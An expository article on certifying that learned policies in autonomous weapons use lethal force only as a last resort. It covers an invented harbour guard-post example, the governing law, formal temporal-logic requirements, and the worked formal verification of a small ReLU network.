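# Certifying that learned policies in autonomous weapons obey limits on force when inputs are new

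## What has to be certified, and what makes an input new

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles, and those systems follow rules that engineers wrote. In newer designs, some of the behaviour is learned from data, which makes it harder to check that the weapon obeys limits on force. Armed forces already set such limits for their people. One of them, familiar from guard duty and policing, allows lethal force only when no less harmful measure would stop the threat in time. An inspector can look for that limit in a set of written rules, but a trained system has no such rule to find, and it will eventually meet situations on which nobody trained or tested it. To certify the weapon, its makers have to produce evidence that it obeys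 the limit even in those situations, and someone with authority has to accept that evidence.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon weapons and tools that use AI, some of them to identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

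### Autonomous weapons

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on them. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that an operator is watching and can override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without further action from the operator.

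A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The department counts a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a specific group, but not a type of vessel, so an operator who sends a weapon after any boat of a certain model has not selected a target in the directive's sense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 version of the directive drops "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

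The 2023 wording may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the new definition to allow the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, to count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The definition affects certification because, if the kill chain is the weapon, evidence about the software in one gun covers only part of what has to be certified.

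### The guard post

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. It does not describe any real weapon, harbour or programme, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

A learned policy, which is a function trained to map what a system senses to what it does next, controls a post that guards a harbour against approaching boats. The post exists to stop hostile boats from crossing a keep-out line 100 m away. Its sensors first detect a boat at 400 m. The policy can hold (do nothing yet), warn, disable the boat, or fire, and only firing is lethal. A warning takes 12 seconds to work because the crew has to notice it, understand it and turn. The fastest boat in the training data does 20 m/s, about 39 knots. An operator switches the post on but does not choose which boats it acts against, so it is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

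Boats are first detected 300 m outside the keep-out line. A boat at 20 m/s covers that distance in 15 seconds. A warning needs 12 seconds to take effect, so it has to go out within the first 3 seconds, while the boat is still at least 340 m away. At 25 m/s the boat reaches the line in exactly 12 seconds, so the warning has to go out at the moment of detection, and no warning can take effect in time against a faster boat.

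Someone chose the 100 m, but the 400 m and the 12 seconds are measurements, one of a sensor and one of how crews behave. Fog would change the first, and a crew that does not understand the language of the warning would change the second. The 20 m/s comes only from the boats that happened to pass during data collection, and the next boat could be faster.

### Learned policies

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, give the standard formal picture. There is a set of states S, which describe what the system can observe, and a set of actions A. A reward function R gives a score to each pairing of a state with an action, and a transition function P gives the probability of each next state after an action. A policy π is a function from S to A. When a neural network represents the policy, its output is usually a probability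 for each action, and the system takes the action with the highest one:

a = argmax π(s)

For a boat at 350 m, the guard post's network might output 0.48 for hold, 0.42 for warn, 0.07 for disable and 0.03 for fire, so the post holds. A slight change in the input could swap the first two figures, and the post would then warn.

Some networks take in only the current observation, while others keep a memory of earlier ones. The difference matters for a limit such as last resort, which can depend on whether the post has already warned a boat and how long ago. A policy that receives only the boat's current position and speed must treat a boat that ignored a warning the same as one that was never warned.

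One of the two main ways to train a policy is imitation. Developers record what skilled people did, in this case a log of approaching boats and the action a human guard took each time. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. The trained network reproduces the guards' habits, including bad ones, on boats like those in the log. It also outputs an action for other kinds of boats, even though the log doesn't show what a guard would do about them.

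The other way is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule adds or deducts points. Over many encounters, training shifts the weights so that actions that led to higher totals become more probable. No human guard needs to have shown the right action. But deducting points for force does not forbid it, because the policy may still score best by using force. Suppose the rule deducts 100 points when a boat crosses the line and 50 points for firing, and leave disabling aside. If a warning turns back six boats in ten, warning loses 40 points on average, and the best-scoring policy warns. If a warning turns back only four in ten, warning loses 60 points on average, and the best-scoring policy fires at once, including at the four crews in ten who would have turned back. A constraint, in the sense that matters for certification, is a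 condition that the policy's behaviour must never violate, whatever else it achieves. Raising the penalty for firing changes the point at which the policy switches from warning to firing, but does not make the penalty a constraint.

Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so that the policy they test is the one that goes into use. The guard post's policy is frozen in this way. Other systems keep learning in the field, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that test results for those systems describe them only as they were when tested, because they will change.

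An inspector therefore sees only a long list of fixed numbers. A hand-written program might contain a line that permits firing only if 12 seconds have passed since a warning, and the inspector could read that line, dispute it and trace when it applies. In a network the same behaviour, if it is present at all, is spread over thousands or millions of weights, none of which stands for "warn first". According to the U.S. Department of Defense guidebook, the difficulty arises because the patterns a network uses depend on its training data as well as on its design and code. It gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but actually stops for a certain shade of red. The two behaviours look the same in every test with a real stop sign.

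Opacity is a matter of degree, and the guidebook acknowledges that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse fully. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, that a machine poses no new testing problem if it decides by comparing one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, as anti-lock brakes do. Testing gets harder as the number of inputs grows, so a guard-post policy that receives only a distance and a speed is far easier to examine than one that receives camera images.

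### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers separate two questions that everyday speech runs together. Verification asks whether the system meets its stated requirement. Validation asks whether the requirement was the right one, that is, whether a system that meets it does what its users need under conditions as realistic as anyone can arrange. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" for a portion of the data that they hold back to tune a model during training. That is a different thing.)

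Suppose the guard post's written requirement is that it must never fire on a boat more than 150 m away. Its developers might complete verification by proving that the network never selects "fire" beyond that distance. If a fishing boat with a dead engine then drifts in to 140 m and the post fires on it, the post has still met the requirement and the proof is still valid. The requirement itself is wrong because it limited distance when the aim was to make lethal force the last resort, and further verification would never have exposed that mistake. A requirement can also fail in the opposite direction, since a post that always holds fire satisfies every limit on force but protects nothing. The U.S. Department of Defense directive rules this out by specifying in its glossary that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

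The directive's vocabulary also leaves a gap here. Its main safety concern is the unintended engagement, roughly the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a commander means to target hostile boats, firing on one that a warning would have turned away need not count as unintended, but it would still break a rule that force be a last resort. Someone therefore has to write that rule as a separate requirement before anyone can verify that a policy obeys it.

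Certification is a human decision in which an authority decides whether to accept the evidence from verification and validation for a particular use. For American weapons, the approval rules of Directive 3000.09 set out who that authority is and what it must check. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook describes one form, task-based certification, which works much like graded qualifications for human trainees. A system first gets approval for limited operations and specific tasks, and testers withhold approval for tasks on which it has not yet proved trustworthy. The guard post might get a certificate for one harbour in daylight but not for the same harbour at night. The declared places, times, targets and conditions make up a weapon's operating envelope.

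The certificate the authority accepts is a proof or a statistical bound showing that a constraint holds, together with the assumptions under which it holds. For the guard post, one of those assumptions could easily be that no approaching boat exceeds 20 m/s.

### Five ways for an input to be new

A novel input is an input, or a sequence of inputs, unlike those that developers used to train, test or certify the policy. A boat running without lights may therefore be novel to the guard post even if it is routine to a harbour pilot. Developers will never be able to cover every possible input. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook lists varying conditions such as weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Sparrow and colleagues argue that random sampling does not solve this problem, because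 nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use, even where there is no enemy.

It helps to sort new inputs into five kinds, although one encounter can belong to several of them at once.

The mix of inputs can be new even when each input is familiar. This difference between how often situations occur in training or testing and how often they occur in use is called distribution shift. Suppose developers test an armed patrol vehicle on a range where nine people in ten are soldiers, and an army then sends it into a town where nine in ten are bystanders. Every scene in the town might have a close match in the test data. But if the vehicle misjudges one bystander in 50 and one soldier in 1,000, it will make mistakes about six times as often in the town as on the range.

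A measured quantity can also fall outside the range that training covered. The guidebook gives a real precedent from an older weapon with no learned policy, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb. Its designers meant it for static targets such as buildings, whose speed is zero. Aircrews later had to hit moving vehicles and worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. A frozen policy has to handle such a change using only what it learned in training.

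An input can also be new because it shows a kind of object that was absent from the training data. An air-defence policy trained on aeroplanes, helicopters and birds might track a paraglider. If the network can output only those three labels, it will assign the paraglider to one of them, and may well give that label a high probability.

The fourth kind is harder to notice because the input looks familiar and only its meaning has changed. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous ground vehicle designed for American roads that then has to carry out missions in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the left. An oncoming lorry on the vehicle's right is ordinary traffic there, but in the United States it would mean that something had gone badly wrong. The lorry and the road may look much the same in both countries, so a check on the camera image alone could easily pass the input as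 normal.

The last kind of new input is one that an opponent has arranged. Another of the guidebook's examples is a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, built for a low-intensity conflict but moved to a major one where GPS is unavailable. An opponent can cause this by jamming the signal, or can spoof it by broadcasting a false one. The U.S. Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and calls for weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. The other four kinds of input can occur by accident, at a rate one might hope to estimate, but an opponent looks for an input that makes the policy fail and then reuses it. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. An attacker who learns how to approach one guard post without drawing a warning can probably do the same at every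 post that runs the same weights.

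## Stating last resort as a requirement that can be checked

The wording of the guard post's last-resort rule depends partly on which law governs the harbour, because the law of policing and the law of war differ on whether lethal force must be a last resort.

### Where the rule applies

The last-resort rule is well established in policing. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a killing by police is lawful under international human rights law only if the force was necessary, proportionate to the threat and a last resort to protect life. The detail comes from two United Nations standards: a code of conduct from 1979, and a set of Basic Principles on police use of force and guns, which followed in 1990. The Basic Principles permit intentional lethal use of firearms only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", so firing to protect an empty quay would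 fail the test even after repeated warnings. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *The use of force in law enforcement ops* (2016), gives an example of the steps officers should take whenever possible: a verbal warning, a show of force, less-than-lethal force and then lethal force.

National law can be looser. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in Graham v. Connor, an officer's use of force need only be "objectively reasonable", and a mistaken belief can still be reasonable. According to the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force*, 48% of police departments in the 100 largest U.S. cities have adopted some version of a stricter "necessary" standard. Under the center's model policy, force is necessary only if the officer had no other workable option. Engineers writing the rule for a machine face the same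 choice between judging force by beliefs about the situation and judging it by the options that existed.

Armed conflict has no agreed general rule of this kind. Human rights law still applies there, but the more specific law of armed conflict determines which killings are unlawful. Soldiers may not target civilians, or fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture rather than kill an able-bodied enemy fighter when they could safely make the capture.

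Supporters of such a duty can cite Section IX of Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which the ICRC's Assembly adopted. As Kleffner (2012) quotes it, force even against people whom soldiers may lawfully attack "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The argument for this limit starts from military need, which is the reason the law permits killing in war at all. If a patrol finds an enemy soldier asleep and can take him prisoner at no risk, killing him achieves nothing that capture would not. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, adds that states themselves agreed to and codified important restraints on deadly force, so the duty would not be new.

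Opponents answer that an enemy fighter is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and that he can gain protection at any moment by surrendering. A soldier who has to judge under fire whether capture is feasible may die while doing so. At an expert meeting reported by the ICRC (2008), participants discussed both whether Section IX stated existing law and whether armed forces could apply it in practice. *Out of the loop*, a legal analysis of autonomous weapons, describes the existing prohibitions as already balancing military necessity against humanity. On that view, there is little room for a further test of necessity for each killing. The argument about the soldier's safety is weaker for a machine, since a navy can replace a gun mount, but it still applies where people behind the keep-out line are in danger.

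Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo brought the question to autonomous weapons in *Jus in Bello Necessity, the Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). They start from the just-war principle of necessity in the conduct of war, which they take to include a requirement of minimal force. As Blanchard notes in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023), they also discuss how hard it is to keep lethal and non-lethal force apart in such weapons. The guard post has this problem too. A shot at an engine can hit the person steering, and a crew whose boat sinks in winter may drown, so "disable" is a lesser measure only in that it kills less often.

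It can also be unclear which body of law governs a particular harbour. According to an ICRC report on another expert meeting, some experts held that the rules on hostilities displace policing rules in any armed conflict. Others held that policing rules prevail in civil wars because the rules on hostilities are not precise enough there. A third group held that the answer depends on circumstances such as the intensity of the violence and who controls the area. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues that the law of war would never be the only legal frame for autonomous weapons, and often not the main one.

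A commander can make last resort a requirement for a particular weapon through rules of engagement, which are orders on when a force may use weapons. These rules can be stricter than the law. A navy could order that the guard post fire only as a last resort, even in a war whose law did not require it, and the order would apply whichever side is right about Section IX.

Just-war theory also uses "last resort" for the condition that peaceful alternatives must have failed before a state goes to war. A state can meet that condition and still fire on boats that a warning would have turned back. This section concerns only the decision to fire.

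### A rule about what came before

The simplest way to write the constraint is as a rule about history: the post may fire on a boat only after a warning and a failed attempt at something less. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, can express this exactly. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe its usual forward-looking form, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Past-time versions add a mirror image of ◇, written ◆ here, which means "at some earlier moment". The first version of the constraint is then:

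□( fire(b) → ( ◆[12,60] warn(b) ∧ ◆[0,60] failed(b) ) )

The letter b stands for one boat that the post is tracking. fire(b) is true when the post fires on that boat, warn(b) when it begins a warning, and failed(b) when an attempt to disable the boat has just ended without slowing it. The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The numbers in brackets are a window in seconds, counted back from the present. The formula means that whenever the post fires on a boat, it must have begun a warning to that boat between 12 and 60 seconds earlier, and an attempt to disable the boat must have failed within the last 60 seconds.

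The warning window has a lower limit of 12 so that the post can't begin a warning and fire half a second later. It also needs the upper limit of 60, because otherwise a fishing boat warned in the morning would still count as warned when it returned in the afternoon.

An auditor can check this version from a log. For each shot, a short program looks up the last warning and the last failed attempt for that boat and compares the times. Nobody has to judge what the crew intended. The check depends on the tracker, because if the tracker confuses two boats that cross paths, the log will show the first boat's warning as given to the second.

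The first version is weak because the legal rule concerns whether any alternative remained, and a list of past steps is only a rough sign of that. Some police departments train officers on a "continuum" that matches levels of force to levels of resistance. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice objects that such schemes can require officers to escalate step by step even where less force would have ended the encounter. The first version has the same fault, since it permits firing after one failed attempt even if a second would probably work.

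### A rule about what would have worked

The second version addresses the alternatives directly:

□( fire(b) → ( P(threat(b) | h) ≥ α ∧ for every m in M, P(m stops b within T | h) ≤ β ) )

Here h is everything the post has sensed up to that moment, and P( … | h) is a probability given h. The statement threat(b) means the boat will kill or seriously injure someone unless the post stops it. M is the list of lesser measures, and T is the time left before the boat reaches the keep-out line. The thresholds α and β are numbers between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, the post may fire only if the boat is at least 95% likely to be a threat to life and no lesser measure has more than a 5% chance of stopping it in time.

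M has to include combinations of measures. Suppose a warning turns back six boats in ten, and disabling stops seven in ten of the boats that ignore a warning. Then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of boats get past both, so a warning followed by disabling stops 88%, much better than either measure alone.

Logs can't settle whether the post met this version, because once it has fired, no sensor can record whether the crew would have turned. Someone has to predict that using a model of boats and crews. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe ethical-reasoning software that uses a set of mechanisms, each a rule for what makes some outcome happen. To find out whether an action caused an outcome, the software switches the action off in the model, recomputes, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. An auditor could do the same for the guard post by replacing "fire"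 with "warn" and recomputing the boat's path. The result is only as reliable as the mechanism that links warnings to boats turning.

Past encounters can help estimate that mechanism, but the data come only from boats that the post chose to warn. If the post has always fired on fast boats without warning them, the log contains no data on how those boats respond to warnings.

There is also a loophole, because the formula looks only at the moment of firing. If the post holds for 4 seconds against a boat at 20 m/s, it misses the 3-second window for a warning, and a later shot may satisfy the formula because the post waited. The requirement therefore needs a duty to act early:

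□( approach(b) → ◇[0,d] warn(b) ), where d = 300/v − 12

This is a timed form of what Sogokon and colleagues call a response pattern, in which one event must always lead to another. The statement approach(b) is true when the post first detects a boat b heading for the line at speed v. The post then has d seconds to warn the boat. At 10 m/s, d is 18 seconds. Above 25 m/s, d is negative and the post no longer has to give a warning.

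### Three boats

Suppose a boat approaches at 30 m/s and will reach the line in 10 seconds. The first version forbids firing until 12 seconds after the warning, when the boat is already 60 m inside the line, so an attacker could get past the post by using a fast enough boat. The second version skips the warning, since it has no chance of working in time, and considers disabling the boat instead. If an attempt to disable it takes 4 seconds and still has a fair chance of working, the post must make one attempt, and perhaps a second, before firing. But speed does not show hostility, since a police launch or an ambulance boat might approach just as fast, and without a warning the post has no evidence of how the crew responds to one. The decision then depends mostly on the threat estimate.

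The next boat is slower, at 10 m/s. The post warns it on detection, and an attempt to disable it fails after 16 seconds. Two seconds later the crew raise their hands. Every view of the law now requires the post to hold its fire, but the first version permits a shot for another 42 seconds because the warning and the failed attempt are still inside their time windows. Under the second version, the threat estimate should fall and forbid firing, but only if the sensors detect the raised hands and the model treats them as a sign of surrender. If the post senses only distance and speed, it cannot distinguish attackers from a crew who surrender while their throttle is stuck.

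The third case is the fishing boat with the dead engine, this time drifting towards the harbour at 1 m/s. The crew cannot obey the warning, and disabling a dead engine does not slow the boat, so the first version permits firing. The second might too, because warning and disabling have almost no chance of keeping this boat outside the line. The definition of threat(b) should save the crew, because it is based on danger to life. If engineers had defined a threat as a boat that will cross the line, the second version would have allowed the post to kill them. A longer list of measures would also help, since the boat needs five minutes to drift to the line and the harbour could send a tug. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice would have officers consider whether a person is physically and mentally able to comply, and engineers could add that condition to either formula.

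The second version is closer to the law. If the first version exempts boats that arrive before they can be warned and bans firing after surrender, it is still useful alongside the second because auditors can check it without a model.

### Choosing the thresholds

Someone has to choose α and β by judging which errors are worse, because no measurement supplies them. For example, 100 hostile boats might each have a 10% chance of being stopped by disabling and no chance of being stopped by anything else short of firing. With β = 0.05, the post may not fire on any of them, and about 90 get through. With β = 0.2, it may fire on all of them, including about ten that disabling would have stopped. Which result is worse surely depends on what lies behind the line.

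The other threshold, α, sets how often the post may be wrong about whether a boat is a threat. If the post's estimates are calibrated, 95 in every 100 boats with an estimate of 0.95 are threats. Setting α = 0.95 then allows as many as one in 20 of the boats the post fires on to be harmless. If the estimates are not calibrated for boats of a new kind, α does not guarantee this limit.

Simpson and Müller argue that the tolerance for wrongful killings by robots need not be zero. Their argument rests on a claim about when it is permissible to impose risks on people, which they acknowledge is somewhat controversial. Aviation offers a precedent for specifying such a tolerance. Sogokon and colleagues cite U.S. guidance that the limit on risk from uncrewed aircraft should be no stricter than the accepted death rate in general aviation, which regulators count per 100,000 flight hours. A harbour authority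 could similarly use the record of human guards as its benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because most people who fly in light aircraft choose to, whereas a fishing crew has not agreed to be put at risk.

### What Dennis and Fisher proved

Researchers have proved a property much like the second version for machines simpler than the guard post. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built a software agent that chooses among plans using a ranking of ethical principles. One case was an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Harming people ranks as worst, followed by harming animals, then damaging the aircraft, then damaging property. A separate planner supplies possible landing sites, each labelled with the principles that landing there would violate. A field with people in it violates the principle against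 harming people, an empty road risks property damage, and an empty field violates nothing.

The researchers used model checking, in which a program tests a logical property on every possible execution of a system. They confirmed that, for every combination of available sites, the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field. More generally, they proved that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it takes the least unethical one. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that the checking was slow, taking four days for four properties.

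Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, show how such a proof works. Their robot is meant to keep people from falling into a hole, and a component called a consequence engine simulates each available action and filters out the worse ones. To test the engine alone, they gave it four abstract actions. Each could come with any mix of four bad outcomes, such as a human in the hole or a collision, which makes 65,536 combinations. In every one, if the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, it had predicted the same for all the others. In simplified notation:

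□( ( selected(a) ∧ B(harm(a)) ) → B(harm(a′)) ), for every other action a′

B means "the system believes that", so the proof shows that the robot harms someone only when it believes every alternative is harmful. Nobody has proved the formula without the Bs, which would mean that the robot harms someone only when every alternative really is harmful.

The same paper shows that the engine can follow its priorities correctly and still fail to prevent harm. In a simulation, the engine controlled a robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. One human never fell in. The other fell in 71.9% of the time, because the robot always moved first to a far corner, which put the hole between the robot and that human. The engine followed its priorities throughout, but it looked only one action ahead, so it did not predict that a harmless first move would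 leave the robot unable to help later. The guard post that waits 4 seconds has the same flaw.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what "knows" means. For the aircraft, knowledge meant the labels on the plans, which the agent took as given. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found this to be common. The case studies it surveyed either used very simple methods to establish the facts or relied on an "oracle" to supply them, and Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that vetoes unlawful attacks, assumed accurate identification of targets. A proof of this kind remains valid even if the guard post wrongly labels a warning as useless and fires on a crew that would have turned. It would also be valid for a post that never predicted harm, since such a post would never knowingly do wrong. American courts require an officer's mistake to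 be reasonable, but the theorem has no such requirement.

The programs in these proofs also consisted of explicit rules. A learned policy may have no stage where it labels plans, and nothing an analyst could treat as a belief. Dennis and Fisher accept that formal verification of systems that learn their ethics from data may currently be out of reach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations In Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have since proposed a logic for checking a learning agent's policy against its obligations and then modifying the policy to meet them. That moves the method closer to learned policies, but the designer still has to supply the obligations.

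### The objection that necessity cannot be formalised

Human Rights Watch doubts that any machine could apply the rule, however well it is written. Police officers judge a threat from tone of voice, facial expression and context, and can often read another person's intentions because they are human too. They can also talk someone down, which is why the Basic Principles stress training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. People may behave differently in front of a machine, for instance by showing fear that it misclassifies as hostility. In the second version, the machine's estimate of P(threat) would be wrong, and its list M would lack talking the person down, the measure most likely to work.

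Part of this is a forecast that machines will never manage some human skill, and such forecasts have often been wrong. A guard post with a loudspeaker and a language model could at least hold a conversation with a crew. The legal language is a harder problem. Sogokon and colleagues describe similar difficulties in formalising traffic law. German rules forbid a driver who changes lanes to overtake from endangering anyone behind, and researchers had to choose their own exact meaning for "endangered". Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, did the same for "reasonable care", and critics replied that its rules ensure the car does not cause an accident when they should have aimed to avoid accidents altogether. Similarly, a guard post could satisfy its formulas and still kill someone whom a sensible guard would have spared.

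Explicit rules can also surprise the people who wrote them. Dennis and Fisher report on a smart-home program that followed the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm may be a side effect of a good result but never the means to it. The house is on fire at night, and people can leave only if the lights are on. The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity. Turning on the lights therefore counted as a harm used as a means to escape, which the rule forbade, so the program did not evacuate the house. The developers had missed this and could not at first agree on how to fix it. Approval of a rule by the people it affects is therefore weak evidence that it is the right rule, and Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing it on specific scenarios. The drifting fishing boat is one such scenario.

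Defenders of formal constraints can reply that the rule need not capture everything necessity means, as long as it errs towards holding fire. Engineers can tighten it by raising α, lowering β, and adding measures to M such as calling a human negotiator. Tightening helps when the policy is unsure, but it also lets more attackers through and doesn't prevent confident mistakes. A policy that gives a surrendering crew a 0.99 probability of being a threat passes any α up to 0.99.

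The other reply is to narrow the use. Human Rights Watch wants to ban some autonomous weapons, including all that target people, and to limit where, for how long and against what types of target the rest can be used. Under such limits, the guard post might be allowed to fire only on uncrewed boats. It would then rarely have to judge intent or surrender, but it would have to tell correctly whether anyone is aboard, even if a crew is lying flat in a low hull.

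## Proving a property of the neural network

The last-resort formulas describe encounters that unfold over time, but a network that receives only the current observation turns one input into one output. A proof about the network alone therefore covers only single decisions. Extending it to a whole encounter also requires analyzing how each action changes the next input.

A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs, and a forbidden output, and tries to determine whether any input in the set produces that output. If none does, the property that the network never produces the forbidden output holds for the whole set, including inputs nobody has tested. If one does, the verifier can return that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

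### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the guard post's network has two inputs. The first, s, is the boat's speed, scaled so that 1 means 20 m/s. The second, t, is the fraction of the response time remaining. The response time is the 300/v − 12 seconds that the post has to start a useful warning, so t falls from 1 when the sensors detect the boat to 0 at the last moment when a warning would be useful.

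The network gives each action a score, and the margin of "fire" over "hold" is:

m = 2 ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(s + t − 1) − 0.3

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU here is one neuron. Leaving the other two actions aside, the policy fires when m is positive. (With all four in play, a proof that m is never positive would still rule out firing, because "fire" would always lose to "hold".)

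The property to prove is that m is never positive for s from 0 to 1 and t from 0.6 to 1. This means the policy never fires on a boat whose speed is within the training range while at least 60% of the response time is left.

### Interval bounds

The quickest method pushes ranges through the network one step at a time. With these inputs, s − t lies between −1 and 0.4, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, s + t − 1 lies between −0.4 and 1, so the second outputs something between 0 and 1. The margin is largest when the first is as large as possible and the second as small as possible:

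m ≤ 2 × 0.4 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.5

This doesn't prove the property, since a margin of 0.5 would mean firing, but it doesn't show that the policy ever fires either. The first ReLU reaches 0.4 only when s = 1 and t = 0.6, while the second is 0 only when s + t is at most 1. No boat meets both conditions, but the interval method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same s and t.

### Linear bound propagation

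A better method keeps s and t in the calculation until the end. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

kx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope k between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

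For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 0.4, so ReLU(s − t) is at most (2/7)(s − t + 1). The network subtracts the second neuron, so an upper bound on m needs the lower line there, k(s + t − 1). Putting both into the formula gives:

m ≤ (4/7)(s − t + 1) − k(s + t − 1) − 0.3

Every allowed slope k gives a valid bound, and the verifier can search for the k that gives the tightest one. (This slope is the "alpha" in the verifier's name.) With k = 0, the bound is 0.5 again. With k = 4/7, the terms in s cancel and the largest value, at t = 0.6, is about 0.16, which is much tighter but still above zero.

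In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear functions of the layer before it, until only the inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients during training, so it is practical to repeat it many thousands of times.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It divides the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and further divides any case it can't settle.

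One way to divide the problem is by whether a neuron is on or off. If the first neuron is off, it contributes 0, so m is at most −0.3. If it is on, then s is greater than t, which is at least 0.6. That makes s + t − 1 at least 0.2, so the second neuron is on too. Both ReLUs then simply pass their inputs through:

m = 2(s − t) − (s + t − 1) − 0.3 = s − 3t + 0.7

The largest value is at s = 1 and t = 0.6, where m = −0.1. Since m is negative in both cases, the network provably holds fire on every input in the set.

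The verifier can also divide the inputs. Li and colleagues describe a simple rule of halving the longest side, which here means splitting the range of speeds at s = 0.5. In the slow half, s − t is never positive and m is at most −0.3. In the fast half, the second neuron is always on, so it needs no approximation, and the linear bound on m drops to about −0.04. One split is enough here, but larger problems may take tens of thousands of pieces, which a graphics processor can bound at the same time.

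In practice the verifier first runs a quick search for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with one round of bounds on the network's outputs. It splits the problem into smaller cases only if neither step gives an answer. It can end by proving the property, refuting it, or running out of time.

The proof's certified input set is s from 0 to 1 and t from 0.6 to 1. At s = 1.2 and t = 0.6, the margin is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.1, and the policy fires. The boat is moving at 24 m/s and would reach the keep-out line 12.5 seconds after detection. The post had half a second to begin a warning, and 0.3 seconds remain when the policy fires, so a warning would still have worked. The proof is still valid because the boat is outside its input set. At t = 0.6, the policy starts firing just above 22 m/s, only 10% faster than the fastest boat in the training data.

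The other edge of the set also matters, because at s = 1 and t = 0.5 the margin is +0.2, so the policy fires on a boat at 20 m/s when 1.5 seconds remain for a warning. The property is therefore weaker than the last-resort constraint, which forbids firing for as long as a warning would probably work. Running the verifier over all t from 0 to 1 would have revealed this. But a verifier can't determine which speeds to include, because that depends on the boats.

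### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one.

There is a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid that growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a large class. A method that was always fast for any one of these hardest problems would give a fast method for the whole class, and nobody has found one.

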